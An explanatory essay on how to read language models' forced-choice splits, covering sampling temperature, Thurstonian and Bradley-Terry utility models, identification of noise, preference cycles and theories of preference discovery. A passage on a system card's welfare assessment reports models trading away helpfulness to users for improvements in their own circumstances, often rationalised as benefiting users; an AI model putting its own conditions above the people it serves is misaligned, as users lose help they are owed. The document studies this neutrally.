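# Belief uncertainty and preference strength in language model choices

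## What a split between two options is, and how it is measured

To learn what a language model (a program that writes text) favours, researchers often offer it two options and record which one it picks. Its answers to the same question vary, so they ask many times and report the share for each option, such as 60% and 40%. This pair of shares is called a choice split. Large surveys of AI models' values consist of thousands of these splits, and researchers usually read a lopsided split as a strong preference and a nearly even one as a weak preference or none. But a model's answers can vary for reasons other than weak preference, and the split alone does not show why they vary.

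Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, put their questions as forced choices, which allow only "A" or "B" as an answer. Each prompt gives two short descriptions of events, asks which implied state of the world the model would prefer, and tells it to reply with the letter alone. Take two entries from their list of outcomes: "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "The United States implements a national carbon tax to reduce greenhouse gas emissions." In most of their experiments they ask each question ten times, then swap the two options, ask ten times more and pool the counts. Suppose the fall in poverty wins seven of the first ten answers and five of the second ten. That makes twelve out of twenty, a 60/40 split. (The counts are invented, the routine is theirs.)

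The two-option format leaves the model no way to answer "neither" or "it depends". *Mind the Gap* (2026) added two answers, "Equal" and "Depends", to a set of moral dilemmas, then excluded them when ranking the models' values and reported their frequency separately. Most surveys offer only A and B, so any attitude the model has to the pair can only appear as a proportion of A's and B's.

A 60/40 split between the fall in poverty and the carbon tax could come from any of the following:

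- Weak preference. The fall in poverty is better by the model's own lights, though only by a little.
- Value uncertainty. One outcome may be much better, but the model is unsure which, even with all the facts known, because it is unsure how to weigh a present gain for poor people against a climate benefit spread over generations.
- Factual uncertainty. The model is unsure how far a carbon tax would cut emissions, or what it would do to household bills.
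- Wording uncertainty. "Decline by 10%" could mean a tenth of the present rate or ten percentage points, and the text leaves open how high the tax is.
- Indifference. The two outcomes are exactly equally good, and the letter has to come from somewhere.
- Incomplete preferences. The model ranks the two outcomes neither above, below nor equal to one another.

More than one of these explanations can hold at once. They can be tested because they predict different results when somebody improves one of the options or settles one of the uncertain facts.

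### Where the randomness comes from

When the model must answer with a single letter and writes no reasoning first, the randomness enters at one point only. The network reads the prompt and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark). A fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the program draws one token at random according to them. Among the two letters that count as answers, the share of "A" is

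$$P(A) = \frac{e^{u_A/\tau}}{e^{u_A/\tau} + e^{u_B/\tau}}$$

where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the scores of the two letters and $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting that the user of the model chooses. At a temperature of 1, a 60/40 split needs a gap of about 0.41 between the scores.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tests how models choose between investments. It relies on the fact that one pass through the network fixes the scores, so the same prompt yields the same 60% probability every time and only the draw of the token is random. A person who answers a question differently on Monday and on Thursday may have thought of something new in between, but a model that answers "A" and then "B" to the same prompt, with no reasoning in either case, has done the same computation twice and drawn a different token. Repeating the question gives a better estimate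 of the probabilities but no further information. Buchanan and Foster read the scores directly when a model's internals are open to inspection, and estimate the probabilities from repeated answers when the model is proprietary.

The meaning of the 60% therefore depends on how the network arrived at scores 0.41 apart, which the formula does not show. Buchanan and Foster treat the scores as scaled utilities, but they say clearly that the network's design does not guarantee this. They test whether the choices behave as they should if the scores are scaled utilities.

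Written reasoning changes the picture. In *Incoherent Values?* (2026) the researchers put the question used by Mazeika and colleagues in two versions, one that demands only a letter and one that invites the model to reason first and then finish with "Answer: A" or "Answer: B". In the second version each sample begins with a different stretch of text, and the final letter depends on that text. If $r$ stands for a possible piece of reasoning, the overall share of "A" is

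$$P(A) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(A \mid r).$$

Suppose that six samples in ten focus on how many people escape poverty and always end in "A", while the other four focus on climate damage and always end in "B". The split is 60/40, but the choice was not close within any single sample. The same split would also appear if every sample covered the same considerations and then ended in "A" with probability 0.6. Here the repeated samples provide extra information, because a researcher can read the texts and see whether they focus on different considerations.

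Splits also depend on sampling temperature: lowering it from 1 to 0.5 turns a 60/40 split into about 69/31 with no change in the network. A model that sometimes answers as one character and sometimes as another will also split wherever the two disagree.

The order of the options and the phrasing of the question also affect the split. Some models lean towards one letter regardless of which option it labels, so Mazeika and colleagues swap the options and pool the counts. To check whether surface changes affect their results, they also translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, reworded the question, replaced "A" and "B" with other labels and placed the comparison inside a long software log. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two OpenAI models, the utilities they computed under these variants correlated strongly with one another.

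That is good evidence that the broad ranking of outcomes survives rewording, but weaker evidence about any one split, because a correlation over many outcomes can stay high while preferences within individual close pairs change. Buchanan and Foster found something similar in the twelve models they tested. The models' order of preference between investments stayed fairly stable, but the strength of those preferences did not. Moving an option to another place in the menu could change the value a model attached to it, and adding a third option that was plainly worse could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two to the other. This instability showed in the models' choices only when the options were nearly tied, as they are in a 60/40 split.

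Twenty answers is also a small sample. A fair coin gives twelve or more heads in twenty throws about one time in four, so a count of twelve cannot by itself rule out an even split, in which case there would be no 60/40 split to explain. A thousand answers would fix the share to within about three percentage points. Mazeika and colleagues report that for GPT-4o the number of samples affected their estimates more than the temperature did.

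### Utility, belief and expected utility

The rival readings use three terms from decision theory. Utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is to the chooser, who prefers one outcome to another exactly when the first has a higher utility. Belief is the probability the chooser gives to a state of the world. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the chooser's beliefs.

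Someone is choosing between the beach and the cinema for Saturday. The beach is worth 10 in sunshine and 0 in rain, and the cinema is worth 6 in any weather. If she thinks sunshine is 70% likely, the beach has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and she goes to the beach. If the forecast worsens and her belief in sunshine falls to 50%, the beach's expected utility drops to 5 and she goes to the cinema. She would also go to the cinema if the forecast stayed at 70% and a better film, worth 8, came on. A friend who sees only that she changed her plans cannot tell whether her beliefs or her values changed, unless he knows that the forecast stayed the same.

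Her choices under uncertain weather also give meaning to the size of a difference in utility. If we know only that she ranks the sunny beach above the cinema and the cinema above the rainy beach, utilities of 10, 6 and 0 fit her ranking no better than 10, 1 and 0. But if she is exactly torn between the beach and the cinema when sunshine is 60% likely, the cinema's utility must be 60% of the way from the rainy beach's to the sunny beach's. This fixes the ratios between differences in utility, though the zero and unit of the scale remain arbitrary.

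Economists call an option with several possible results a lottery. The beach is a lottery, and so is the carbon tax in the forced choice, although nobody has stated the odds that the tax cuts emissions by much or by little. A chooser who compares the tax with the fall in poverty has to estimate those odds.

How often a chooser picks an option, how much better the option is for the chooser, and how sure the chooser is that it is better are three different quantities. A shopper who sees the same loaf at two prices a penny apart takes the cheaper one nearly every time. The difference is trivial to her, but she has no doubt about it. A patient faces two treatments, exactly one of which will cure him, and thinks the first has a 60% chance of being the right one. If a cure is worth 100 and failure 0, the expected utilities are 60 and 40, so if he simply maximises expected utility he takes the first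 treatment every time he is asked. Both splits are near 100/0, although the patient has far more at stake and is much less sure, so the split alone doesn't show the stakes or the chooser's confidence.

Inferring the strength of a preference from a 60/40 split requires an assumption about why the choices vary. Mazeika and colleagues use the Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome a utility that varies randomly around a mean. Under other assumptions, the same 60% would indicate a degree of confidence, or no attitude at all.

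### Who uses splits, and for what

Surveys of models' values use these splits the most. Mazeika and colleagues collected forced choices over 500 outcomes from 23 models. They took more decisive splits in larger models as a sign that the models' preferences were becoming more complete, and they used the fitted utilities to compute rates of exchange between goods. One of their best-known results is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. This is a claim about the strength of the model's preferences, but it is based on how often the model chose each option. Buchanan and Foster studied attitudes to risk for a more practical reason. People have begun to let models handle investments and negotiations, so a model's attitude to risk matters to its client. Every model they tested was risk averse, to differing degrees.

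Work on the possible welfare of AI systems uses the same kind of data. The Center for AI Safety, which also took part in *Utility Engineering*, publishes an AI Wellbeing Index. As part of that project, its researchers construct texts and images that maximise a model's expressed preferences, using only forced choices as the training signal.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, includes two tests of task preferences in its welfare assessment. For the first, Anthropic wrote families of tasks that differ in one respect, such as difficulty or harmfulness, and counted how often the model picked each task over a fixed set of reference tasks. For the second, it offered the model pairs of realistic tasks over fifty rounds and used the results to compute an Elo rating for each of 3,640 tasks. Elo is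 the system that ranks chess players by their results against one another. On the standard chess scale, a 60% score corresponds to a lead of about 70 points, so the rating formula itself converts how often a task is chosen into a size of preference. The model favoured inventive and high-stakes tasks, and harmful tasks came last.

Another test in the same assessment asked the model to trade an improvement in its own circumstances, such as being able to end conversations, against a gain in its helpfulness to users. Mythos 5.1 chose the improvement in 25% of trades, against 41% for Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model. This figure resembles a choice split but is an average over many different trades, so a model that gave the same answer every time it saw a given trade could still produce it. In 71% of the responses that chose the improvement, the model argued that the change would benefit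 users, and when Anthropic set those responses aside the rate fell to 13%. Anthropic writes that model character, tone, awareness of being tested and welfare may all affect such results, and that it cannot yet cleanly separate them.

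## The split as a graded preference

Researchers who read a 60/40 split as a weak preference can rank outcomes and also say how far apart they are on a single scale. This idea came from the psychology of perception about a century ago and has an exact mathematical form.

### From reversals to distances

A person asked which of two weights is heavier will always be right when they weigh 100 and 200 grams, but often wrong when they weigh 100 and 102. The closer the weights are, the closer the answers come to an even split. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone built on this pattern in his law of comparative judgment, which infers the distance between two things from how often people confuse them. The method needs no physical scale, so it works for the seriousness of crimes as well as for weights.

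Thurstone explained the confusion by supposing that the same thing makes a slightly different impression each time. The matching assumption for a language model is that an outcome $x$ gets a new utility each time the model evaluates it, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_x$ and standard deviation $\sigma_x$. The model then picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. In economics, a random utility model is any model that gives each option a utility with a fixed part and a random part. The Thurstonian model is the version whose random parts follow normal distributions.

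The choice probability follows in a few steps. The model picks $x$ over $y$ whenever $U_x - U_y$ is above zero. If the two utilities vary independently, their difference also follows a normal distribution. Its mean is $\mu_x - \mu_y$. Its variance is $\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2$, because fluctuations in either utility spread the difference out and the subtraction does not cancel them. The square root of that sum is the combined noise. Subtracting the mean from the difference and dividing by the combined noise gives a standard normal quantity $Z$, and $U_x - U_y > 0$ then amounts to

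$$Z > -\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}.$$

Since the bell curve is symmetric, the probability of this is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point.

When $x$ is better on average, $y$ wins only if the random parts favor it by more than the gap between the means. Large fluctuations are rarer than small ones, so $y$ wins less often as the gap grows. With a combined noise of 1, the model chooses $x$ 60% of the time when the gap is 0.25, 84% when it is 1 and 98% when it is 2.

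Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at a close relative of this formula in 1952. They gave each item a positive strength $w$ and let $x$ beat $y$ with probability $w_x/(w_x + w_y)$. This too is a random utility model, as one can see by imagining that each option has an alarm clock which rings at a random time, sooner on average for stronger options. The option whose clock rings first wins. If the times follow exponential distributions with rates $w_x$ and $w_y$, the chance that the clock of $x$ rings first is

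$$P(x \succ y) = \int_0^\infty w_x e^{-w_x t}\, e^{-w_y t}\, dt = \frac{w_x}{w_x + w_y} = \frac{e^{\theta_x}}{e^{\theta_x} + e^{\theta_y}},$$

where $\theta$ is the logarithm of the strength. Taking minus the logarithm of the ringing time as the utility gives $\theta$ plus a random part with the same distribution for every option. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026), a theoretical work on fitting models to people with differing preferences, uses this standard construction alongside the Thurstonian one. Economists call the result the logit model. In practice it differs little from Thurstone's with equal noise.

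The last expression has the same shape as the formula that turns a network's scores for "A" and "B" into probabilities, with $\theta$ in place of the score divided by the temperature. This resemblance doesn't show that the network's choices fit Bradley and Terry's model, because the token formula holds for any pair of scores, even scores that change arbitrarily with the pairing. Bradley and Terry's model adds the claim that each outcome has one number, which stays the same whatever it is compared with. Under the model, if $x$ beats $y$ 60% of the time and $y$ beats $z$ 60% of the time, then $x$ must beat $z$ about 69% of the time, because the gaps in $\theta$ add up. This prediction would not follow if the splits reflected nothing about value.

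### Five hundred outcomes on one scale

Mazeika and colleagues give the fullest argument that language models' choices fit a single scale. Their 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and twenty questions about each pair would come to roughly 2.5 million questions per model, so they asked about only a fraction of the pairs. They first compared each outcome with the same number of randomly chosen others, and fitted a mean and a standard deviation for every outcome so that the predicted choice shares came as near as possible to the observed ones. Then they picked untried pairs whose fitted means were close together and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons, put these pairs to the model, fitted everything again and repeated the cycle. They report that this method, which concentrates questions on pairs whose order is still in doubt, was more accurate than random sampling for the same number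 of questions.

They did this for 18 models with downloadable weights and 5 proprietary ones, and compared the results with each model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Larger models gave more lopsided splits and kept to the same outcome more often when the question changed form. Mazeika and colleagues read this as growing completeness, but cautioned that decisiveness alone doesn't show whether the preferences are coherent or "merely random arrangements". This caveat is serious because a model that chose at random once for each pair, and always repeated that choice, would be perfectly decisive without having any underlying scale.

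Cycles are one way to detect such a model. A cycle occurs when, for example, a model prefers a kayak to a horse, the horse to a flat in New York, and the flat to the kayak. Two of the eight possible patterns of choice among three options are cycles, so a model that chose at random would produce a cycle in about a quarter of triples. In the largest models the rate was below 1%.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the fitted utilities could predict comparisons left out of the fitting. They counted how often the predicted and observed shares favored the same outcome, ignoring by how much. Agreement rose steadily with model size. This is the best evidence in the study for a graded reading, because if a model had no common scale, utilities fitted to some pairs would not predict its choices on the others.

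They looked inside the open models as well. For each outcome they took the network's internal activity while it processed that outcome's description by itself, and trained a linear probe, a simple weighted sum, to produce a mean and a variance from it. In larger models, utilities from the probes predicted the choices almost as well as utilities fitted freely. So the network's activity on reading about one outcome, before any rival appears, already carries much of what is needed to predict how that outcome will fare. Someone who holds that the numbers are only a summary of the answers has to explain this. (The researchers also checked how the utilities behave when the outcomes are lotteries, which brings in the model's beliefs.)

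### What later models show

These models all date from 2023 and 2024. The proprietary ones include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2, and the open ones range from versions of Llama 2 and Qwen to Llama 3.3. The main text gives the number of open models as 18, but the appendix lists 28. Researchers have since applied the method to newer systems, with mixed results.

Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 all 10,296 pairs of 144 teaching scenarios, ten times each. The model's preferences were free of cycles in 99.78% of triples, and a Thurstonian fit matched its majority choice in 92.79% of pairs. The design of the scenarios makes these results easier to achieve. Autenrieth wrote three for each of 48 principles that a panel of education experts had assessed: one that follows the principle, one that is neutral and one that violates it. Any model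 that has learned to favour good teaching will sort many of those pairs easily.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested twenty models, up to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and made each model carry out the option it chose. In one experiment the models chose which of two questions to answer, mostly real ones from Quora, and in another they chose between professional tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model with an extra term for any tendency to favour the option in one position. On the questions, more capable models had fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67 with general capability) and stronger preferences (0.51). Preference strength also rose with capability on the professional tasks (0.55).

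The trend in cycles on the professional tasks is less secure. When Wang and colleagues excluded models that strongly favoured one answer position, the correlation shrank to −0.25 and was no longer statistically significant. They prefer the unfiltered figures because they consider a cycle incoherent whatever causes it. That is fair as a description of behaviour, but the cause matters for the graded reading, because a cycle that comes from a habit of answering "A" is no evidence about how the model values the tasks. The filter also left only thirteen models, too few to show that the trend is absent.

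*Incoherent Values?* is more sceptical. The researchers took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote stronger and weaker versions of each, in seven steps. If the splits track value, the share of choices an outcome wins against a fixed rival should never fall as the outcome improves. GPT-5.4 passed this test in 41.3% of cases when it answered directly and in 58.6% when it reasoned first. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better both ways (54.1% and 74.3%), so coherence did not rise with scale. The test is strict, since one small dip in seven steps counts as a failure. Still, the result is a reason for caution about how much a good fit to a fixed list can establish, and the researchers cite an argument from philosophy that such representations are easy to obtain.

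Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested the assumption of a single scale. Suppose that every item has one score and that the noise has the same distribution for all items. Then if $x$ beats $y$ 60% of the time and $y$ beats $z$ 70% of the time, $x$ must beat $z$ at least 70% of the time, because the gap between $x$ and $z$ is the sum of the gaps between $x$ and $y$ and between $y$ and $z$. Chawla and colleagues asked seven open models to compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, with fifty items in each set. They measured how far the choice rates broke this rule and simulated how far sampling error alone would break it. In nearly every case, the violations were too large for a single scale with equal noise. They persisted when the researchers held the prompt and the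 order of the options fixed.

Mazeika and colleagues can partly avoid this problem because they let each outcome have its own $\sigma$. Suppose three outcomes have means of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the best one has a $\sigma$ of 3 while the others have 0.3. The best outcome beats the middle one 57% of the time, the middle one beats the worst 88% of the time, and the best beats the worst only 63% of the time. These choices break the rule even though they come from a single consistent ranking, because the best outcome is noisy. Unequal noise cannot produce a cycle of majorities, however, since in the Thurstonian formula the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half of the choices. Chawla and colleagues found such a cycle in GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI. Asked whom a runaway car should sacrifice, it picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman,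 and the old woman over the athlete.

A group of voters can produce a cycle of this kind even when each voter's ranking is consistent. If three voters rank three candidates as $xyz$, $yzx$ and $zxy$, then $x$ beats $y$, $y$ beats $z$ and $z$ beats $x$, each by two votes to one. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model's answers may also be a blend of several consistent rankings. They fitted a blend of up to five Bradley-Terry scales, and in most cases it predicted the shares in held-out pairs at least as well as a single scale did. The gains were largest on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives. But for Gemma 4 31B, a recent Google model, one ranking was enough for the moral dilemmas, while the jokes required several. Whether one scale is enough seems to depend on the model and the subject, and a researcher should check this before interpreting distances on a fitted scale.

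### What a 60% share fixes

Even if a single scale fits, the Thurstonian formula contains the gap between the means only as a ratio to the combined noise. A 60% share sets that ratio at about 0.25 but doesn't determine the gap itself. A gap of 0.25 with a combined noise of 1 gives 60%, and so does a gap of 2.5 with a combined noise of 10. A 60% split can therefore be described as a weak preference only if the noise is known to be small.

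The logit version has the same limitation, though less visibly. It sets the size of its random part by convention, so a 60% share always translates into a gap of 0.41. Thurstonian fits often set the size of the noise by convention too. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits utilities for 500 concepts from 12,500 comparisons and sets $\sigma$ at 1 for all of them. The combined noise is then $\sqrt{2}$, and a 60% share becomes a gap of 0.36. Both gaps restate the 60% share in units that the researcher picked, so neither measures how much the model cares.

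The unit has little to do with value, since halving the temperature doubles every gap in the logit formula and leaves the network unchanged. Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted means for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated above 0.99 across temperatures. This supports the ranking and relative spacing of the outcomes, but it can't show that the size of the gaps is stable, because doubling all the numbers doesn't change a correlation. An exchange rate between two goods also survives a change of unit, because it depends on where their fitted utilities are equal.

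### What a third outcome adds

A single pair cannot separate gap from noise, but a set of pairs can do so up to a common unit. Counting shows when the data can fix these quantities to single values, which economists call identification. With $n$ outcomes, each with its own mean and its own $\sigma$, there are $2n$ unknowns. The zero and the unit of the scale are free choices, which leaves $2n - 2$. Each pair gives one share, so there are $n(n-1)/2$ shares. Two outcomes give one share for two unknowns, three give three for four, and four give six for six. Five give ten shares for eight unknowns, enough to test the model as well as fit it. Five hundred outcomes have 998 unknowns and 124,750 possible shares.

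The table shows how the extra comparisons help. Both columns describe a 60/40 split between $x$ and $y$, with the noise divided equally between those two outcomes. The third outcome, $z$, has a utility 2 lower than $y$'s and hardly any noise.

| | Small gap, little noise | Large gap, much noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between $x$ and $y$ | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Combined noise of $x$ and $y$ | 1 | 10 |
| $x$ chosen over $y$ | 60% | 60% |
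| $y$ chosen over $z$ | 99.8% | 61% |
| $x$ chosen over $z$ | 99.9% | 74% |

The noisier an outcome is, the more slowly its share changes as its rivals get better or worse. When the noise is small, $y$ beats a slightly worse rival almost every time, but when it is large, $y$ loses to the same rival nearly four times in ten. Mazeika and colleagues fit a separate $\sigma$ for each outcome, so they could in principle distinguish the columns, which a fit with one fixed $\sigma$ cannot do.

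In practice, a fit can recover the order of the outcomes well and their individual noise badly. The procedure favours pairs whose means lie close together, and these give almost no information about noise, since two equally good outcomes split 50/50 whether $\sigma$ is 0.1 or 100. Pairs that lie very far apart also give little, because their shares all sit near 100%. The useful pairs are in between, but with twenty answers to a pair, the observed share moves in steps of five percentage points. The checks on temperature and on the number of samples compared the fitted means, which doesn't test the noise estimates.

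### What the fitted noise could be

Even a perfectly estimated $\sigma$ gives only the amount of variation, not its cause. Thurstone assumed that utility itself fluctuates between occasions. That cannot be literally true of a model that answers with a single letter, because it computes the same scores each time. The fitted $\sigma$ describes how sharply the probability of choosing the tax responds to the quality of the alternatives, and many things could weaken that response.

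The tax may have a large $\sigma$ because its description doesn't specify the rate, because the model weighs jobs against the climate differently in different comparisons, or because its written reasoning reaches different conclusions in different samples. In the last case, the fit treats the disagreement among samples as noise in the outcomes. This may not describe the disagreement accurately. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* points out that the average of several Thurstonian choosers generally does not follow a Thurstonian formula.

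A lean towards one letter can also be part of the noise. Suppose a model picks the first of two equally good outcomes 95% of the time, and also has a preference for $x$ that would produce a 60/40 split without the lean. In the logit model, it picks $x$ about 97% of the time when $x$ comes first and 7% of the time when $x$ comes second. Pooling the two orders gives 52/48. The preference is as strong as before, but the lean hides most of it in the pooled split. Wang and colleagues avoid this by estimating the lean separately, whereas Mazeika and colleagues pool the orders and take such leans as a sign of indifference.

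### Does it matter, if the utilities predict?

Someone who only wants to forecast a model's choices can accept all of this and still use the utilities. A bookmaker can set good odds on a football match without knowing how much of the uncertainty comes from injuries and how much from the weather. If one utility per outcome predicts thousands of new comparisons, the utilities are useful whatever the noise consists of. They also capture something about the model, since choices with no common structure would not be predictable in this way.

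Recent evidence supports the premise. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted Thurstonian utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes came from four domains: lives saved by religion, lives saved by nationality, animals saved by species, and policies. The fits predicted the direction of held-out choices 94.4% of the time on average and never less than 88.9%.

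These figures test the order of the outcomes much more than the distances between them. A prediction counts as correct if it identifies the outcome that the model picks more often, so a fit that got the order right and every distance wrong would score 100%. Pairs that are far apart are also easy to predict. Chawla and colleagues used a harder test, measuring the error in the predicted shares, which depends on the distances. In that test, a single scale often had a larger error than a blend of several. Accuracy above 90% is therefore strong support for treating the utilities as a ranking, but weaker support for the claim that a 60% share marks a small preference and a 90% share a large one.

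Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the utilities carry over to the models' work. They had each model write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Other language models judged the paired entries without seeing the promised outcomes. Entries written for a favoured outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. Entries written after a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8%, so the models did have room to improve. A model could prefer an outcome without working harder for it, so the result does not show that the models lack preferences. It does limit the reply that appeals to prediction, because the fitted utilities predicted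 answers to the same kind of question very well but did not predict the quality of the work.

The source of the noise also matters when the question changes. Suppose the model chooses the fall in poverty over the carbon tax by 60/40, and we then add the tax rate to the description. If the split came from a small gap in value, and the model had already assumed roughly that rate, the split should hardly change. If it came from uncertainty about the rate, the split could widen to 90/10 or reverse. The utilities fitted to the old wording are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to predict which will happen.

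## The split as uncertainty about which outcome is better

A chooser can have a definite ranking without yet having worked out what it is. Someone with two job offers may know every relevant fact about both and still lean towards the first in the morning and the second in the evening, because she hasn't settled how much living near her parents matters to her. After a month's thought, she may find that one job was much better for her all along. If a language model's choice between the fall in poverty and the carbon tax is like this, one outcome may be far better by the model's own values, and its answers may split 60/40 only because each rests on brief and incomplete thinking.

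Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2021), in *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*, illustrate the idea with a game. A player chooses one of four QR codes, each a grid of 441 squares, and receives a euro for every black square in it. The codes contain 229, 242, 232 and 248 black squares. The player wants as much money as possible, so her ranking of the codes is fixed from the start, but she doesn't know it until she counts. She takes whichever code catches her eye if she has no time to look, and always takes the one with 248 if she has unlimited time.

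Between these extremes, she might look at a few squares picked at random. Suppose she compares only the codes with 248 and 232 black squares, looks at four squares of each and tosses a coin if the samples tie. She will pick the better code about 54% of the time. If she looks at a hundred squares of each, that rises to a little over 70%. The better code is worth sixteen euros more in both cases, so her 54/46 split doesn't show that she hardly cares which code she gets.

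### Strength of preference as strength of evidence

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues turn this into a formula for how choices change with the time $t$ that the chooser has to think. For two options it is

$$P_t(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{u(x)/\lambda(t) + \alpha(x)}}{e^{u(x)/\lambda(t) + \alpha(x)} + e^{u(y)/\lambda(t) + \alpha(y)}}.$$

Here $u$ is the utility, which is fixed but unknown to the chooser. The noise scale $\lambda(t)$ is infinite when there is no time to think, and it usually shrinks over time. The term $\alpha$ is the chooser's initial bias, before she considers anything.

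The odds of $x$ against $y$ are the number of times she picks $x$ divided by the number of times she picks $y$. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues measure the evidence she has gathered by how far thinking moves these odds. Taking logarithms, they define the weight of evidence as

$$w_t(x,y) = \ln(\text{odds after thinking}) - \ln(\text{odds before}) = \frac{u(x) - u(y)}{\lambda(t)}.$$

They then equate strength of preference with strength of evidence, so the chooser prefers $x$ to $y$ more strongly than $z$ to $v$ exactly when $w_t(x,y)$ is greater than $w_t(z,v)$.

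Under this definition, interpreting a split requires knowing what it was before thinking. Suppose someone picks $x$ 30% of the time before thinking and 50% after. Although the final split is even, thinking has raised the odds from 3:7 to 1:1, a weight of about 0.85 in favour of $x$. Moving from 50% to 60% gives a weight of only 0.41. A split that is 60/40 both before and after thinking is no evidence of a preference. In a language model, $\alpha$ could be a lean towards one letter or a stock opinion about carbon taxes.

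The definition also partly supports the graded reading. For a fixed thinking time, a larger gap in utility gives a larger weight of evidence, so splits order pairs by preference strength, provided that the noise is the same for every pair. The disagreement is over what the noise is. In this theory it is ignorance, which thinking reduces. A chooser who knew her ranking perfectly would take the better code every time, however small the gap, just as the shopper takes the cheaper loaf.

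Someone could test whether there is a fixed utility to discover. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that, under some standard conditions, choices follow their formula if and only if ranking the pairs by weight of evidence gives the same order at every thinking time. The test for a language model is to cap its written reasoning at several lengths and check whether the pairs keep their order. If the model favours $x$ over $y$ more strongly than $z$ over $v$ after a hundred words, but less strongly after a thousand, a single hidden utility cannot explain both results.

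### Some pairs are harder to compare

Two outcomes can be hard to compare because they differ in kind, as well as because they are close in value. A 10% fall in poverty is clearly better than a 9% fall, though the gap is small, but either is much harder to compare with a tax. *Random Choice and Learning* (Natenzon, 2019) models this with a chooser who learns her own utilities from noisy signals.

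She begins with the same vague expectation about every option, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For each option she then receives a signal equal to its true utility plus an error with variance $1/p$, where $p$ is the precision of her information. She updates her expectations by Bayes' rule and takes the option with the highest expected utility. The errors on two options can be correlated, and the correlation $\sigma$ represents how easy the two are to compare. If the same error affects both signals, it cancels out when she compares them. The probability of choosing $x$ from the pair is

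$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{p}\,(\mu_x - \mu_y)}{\sqrt{2(1-\sigma)}}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the true utility. When $\sigma$ is 0 this is Thurstone's formula with equal noise. A gap in utility that gives a 60/40 split at $\sigma = 0$ gives 87/13 at $\sigma = 0.95$, although neither the gap nor the precision has changed.

Natenzon's 2016 talk, *Preference reversal or limited sampling?*, applies the theory to an experiment in which female túngara frogs chose between recorded male calls. The frogs picked call B over call A 63% of the time, A over C 84% of the time, and B over C 69% of the time. The fitted utilities are about 1.96 for B, 0.45 for A and −0.57 for C. The frogs therefore chose B over C less consistently than A over C, even though the utility gap is widest between B and C and narrowest between A and C. In the fitted model, this is because A and C have a similarity of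 0.95, while B and C have a similarity of 0.

These shares break the rule that Chawla and colleagues tested in language models. If all the calls had equal and independent noise, B should have beaten C at least 84% of the time. Natenzon's theory therefore offers another explanation for the violations that Chawla and colleagues found, and it needs only a single ranking. Like unequal noise, it cannot explain the cycle they found in GPT-OSS 20B.

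The theory also explains why a third option can change the choice between two others. When call C joined A and B, A's share rose from 37% to 55% and B's fell from 63% to 28%. No random utility model allows an option to gain share when another is added, but learning can produce this effect. If a frog can reliably compare only A and C, and hears that A is better, three of the six possible rankings remain. A comes top in two of them, so A pulls ahead of B although the frog has learned nothing about B directly. Buchanan and Foster's result with a plainly worse third investment might have a similar cause. So this kind of instability doesn't prove that a chooser has no ranking. But the frog data are weak evidence for the theory, since they come from about a hundred females for each pair of calls, and some of the variation could be differences between frogs.

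### The logit formula from the cost of information

In both theories so far, the chooser takes whatever signals she happens to get. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), Matějka and McKay let her decide what to find out. She has prior beliefs about what each option is worth to her and can ask any questions she likes before choosing. Asking lowers her payoff by $\lambda$ for each unit by which she expects to reduce her uncertainty, measured by entropy. This reduction in payoff is proportional to the average number of yes-or-no questions she needs. The theory is called rational inattention because she ignores whatever is not worth learning.

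Let $P_x^0$ be the overall probability that she picks $x$, averaged over everything the utilities might turn out to be. Let $P_x(u)$ be the probability that she picks $x$ when the utilities are in fact $u$. Raising $P_x(u)$ a little brings in the utility $u_x$. It also costs $\lambda \ln\left(P_x(u)/P_x^0\right)$ in information, because she has to learn something in order to depart from what she would usually do. With the best possible plan, the benefit minus the cost is the same for $x$ and $y$, since otherwise she would gain by moving some probability from one to the other. Solving for the probability gives

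$$P_x(u) = \frac{P_x^0\, e^{u_x/\lambda}}{P_x^0\, e^{u_x/\lambda} + P_y^0\, e^{u_y/\lambda}}.$$

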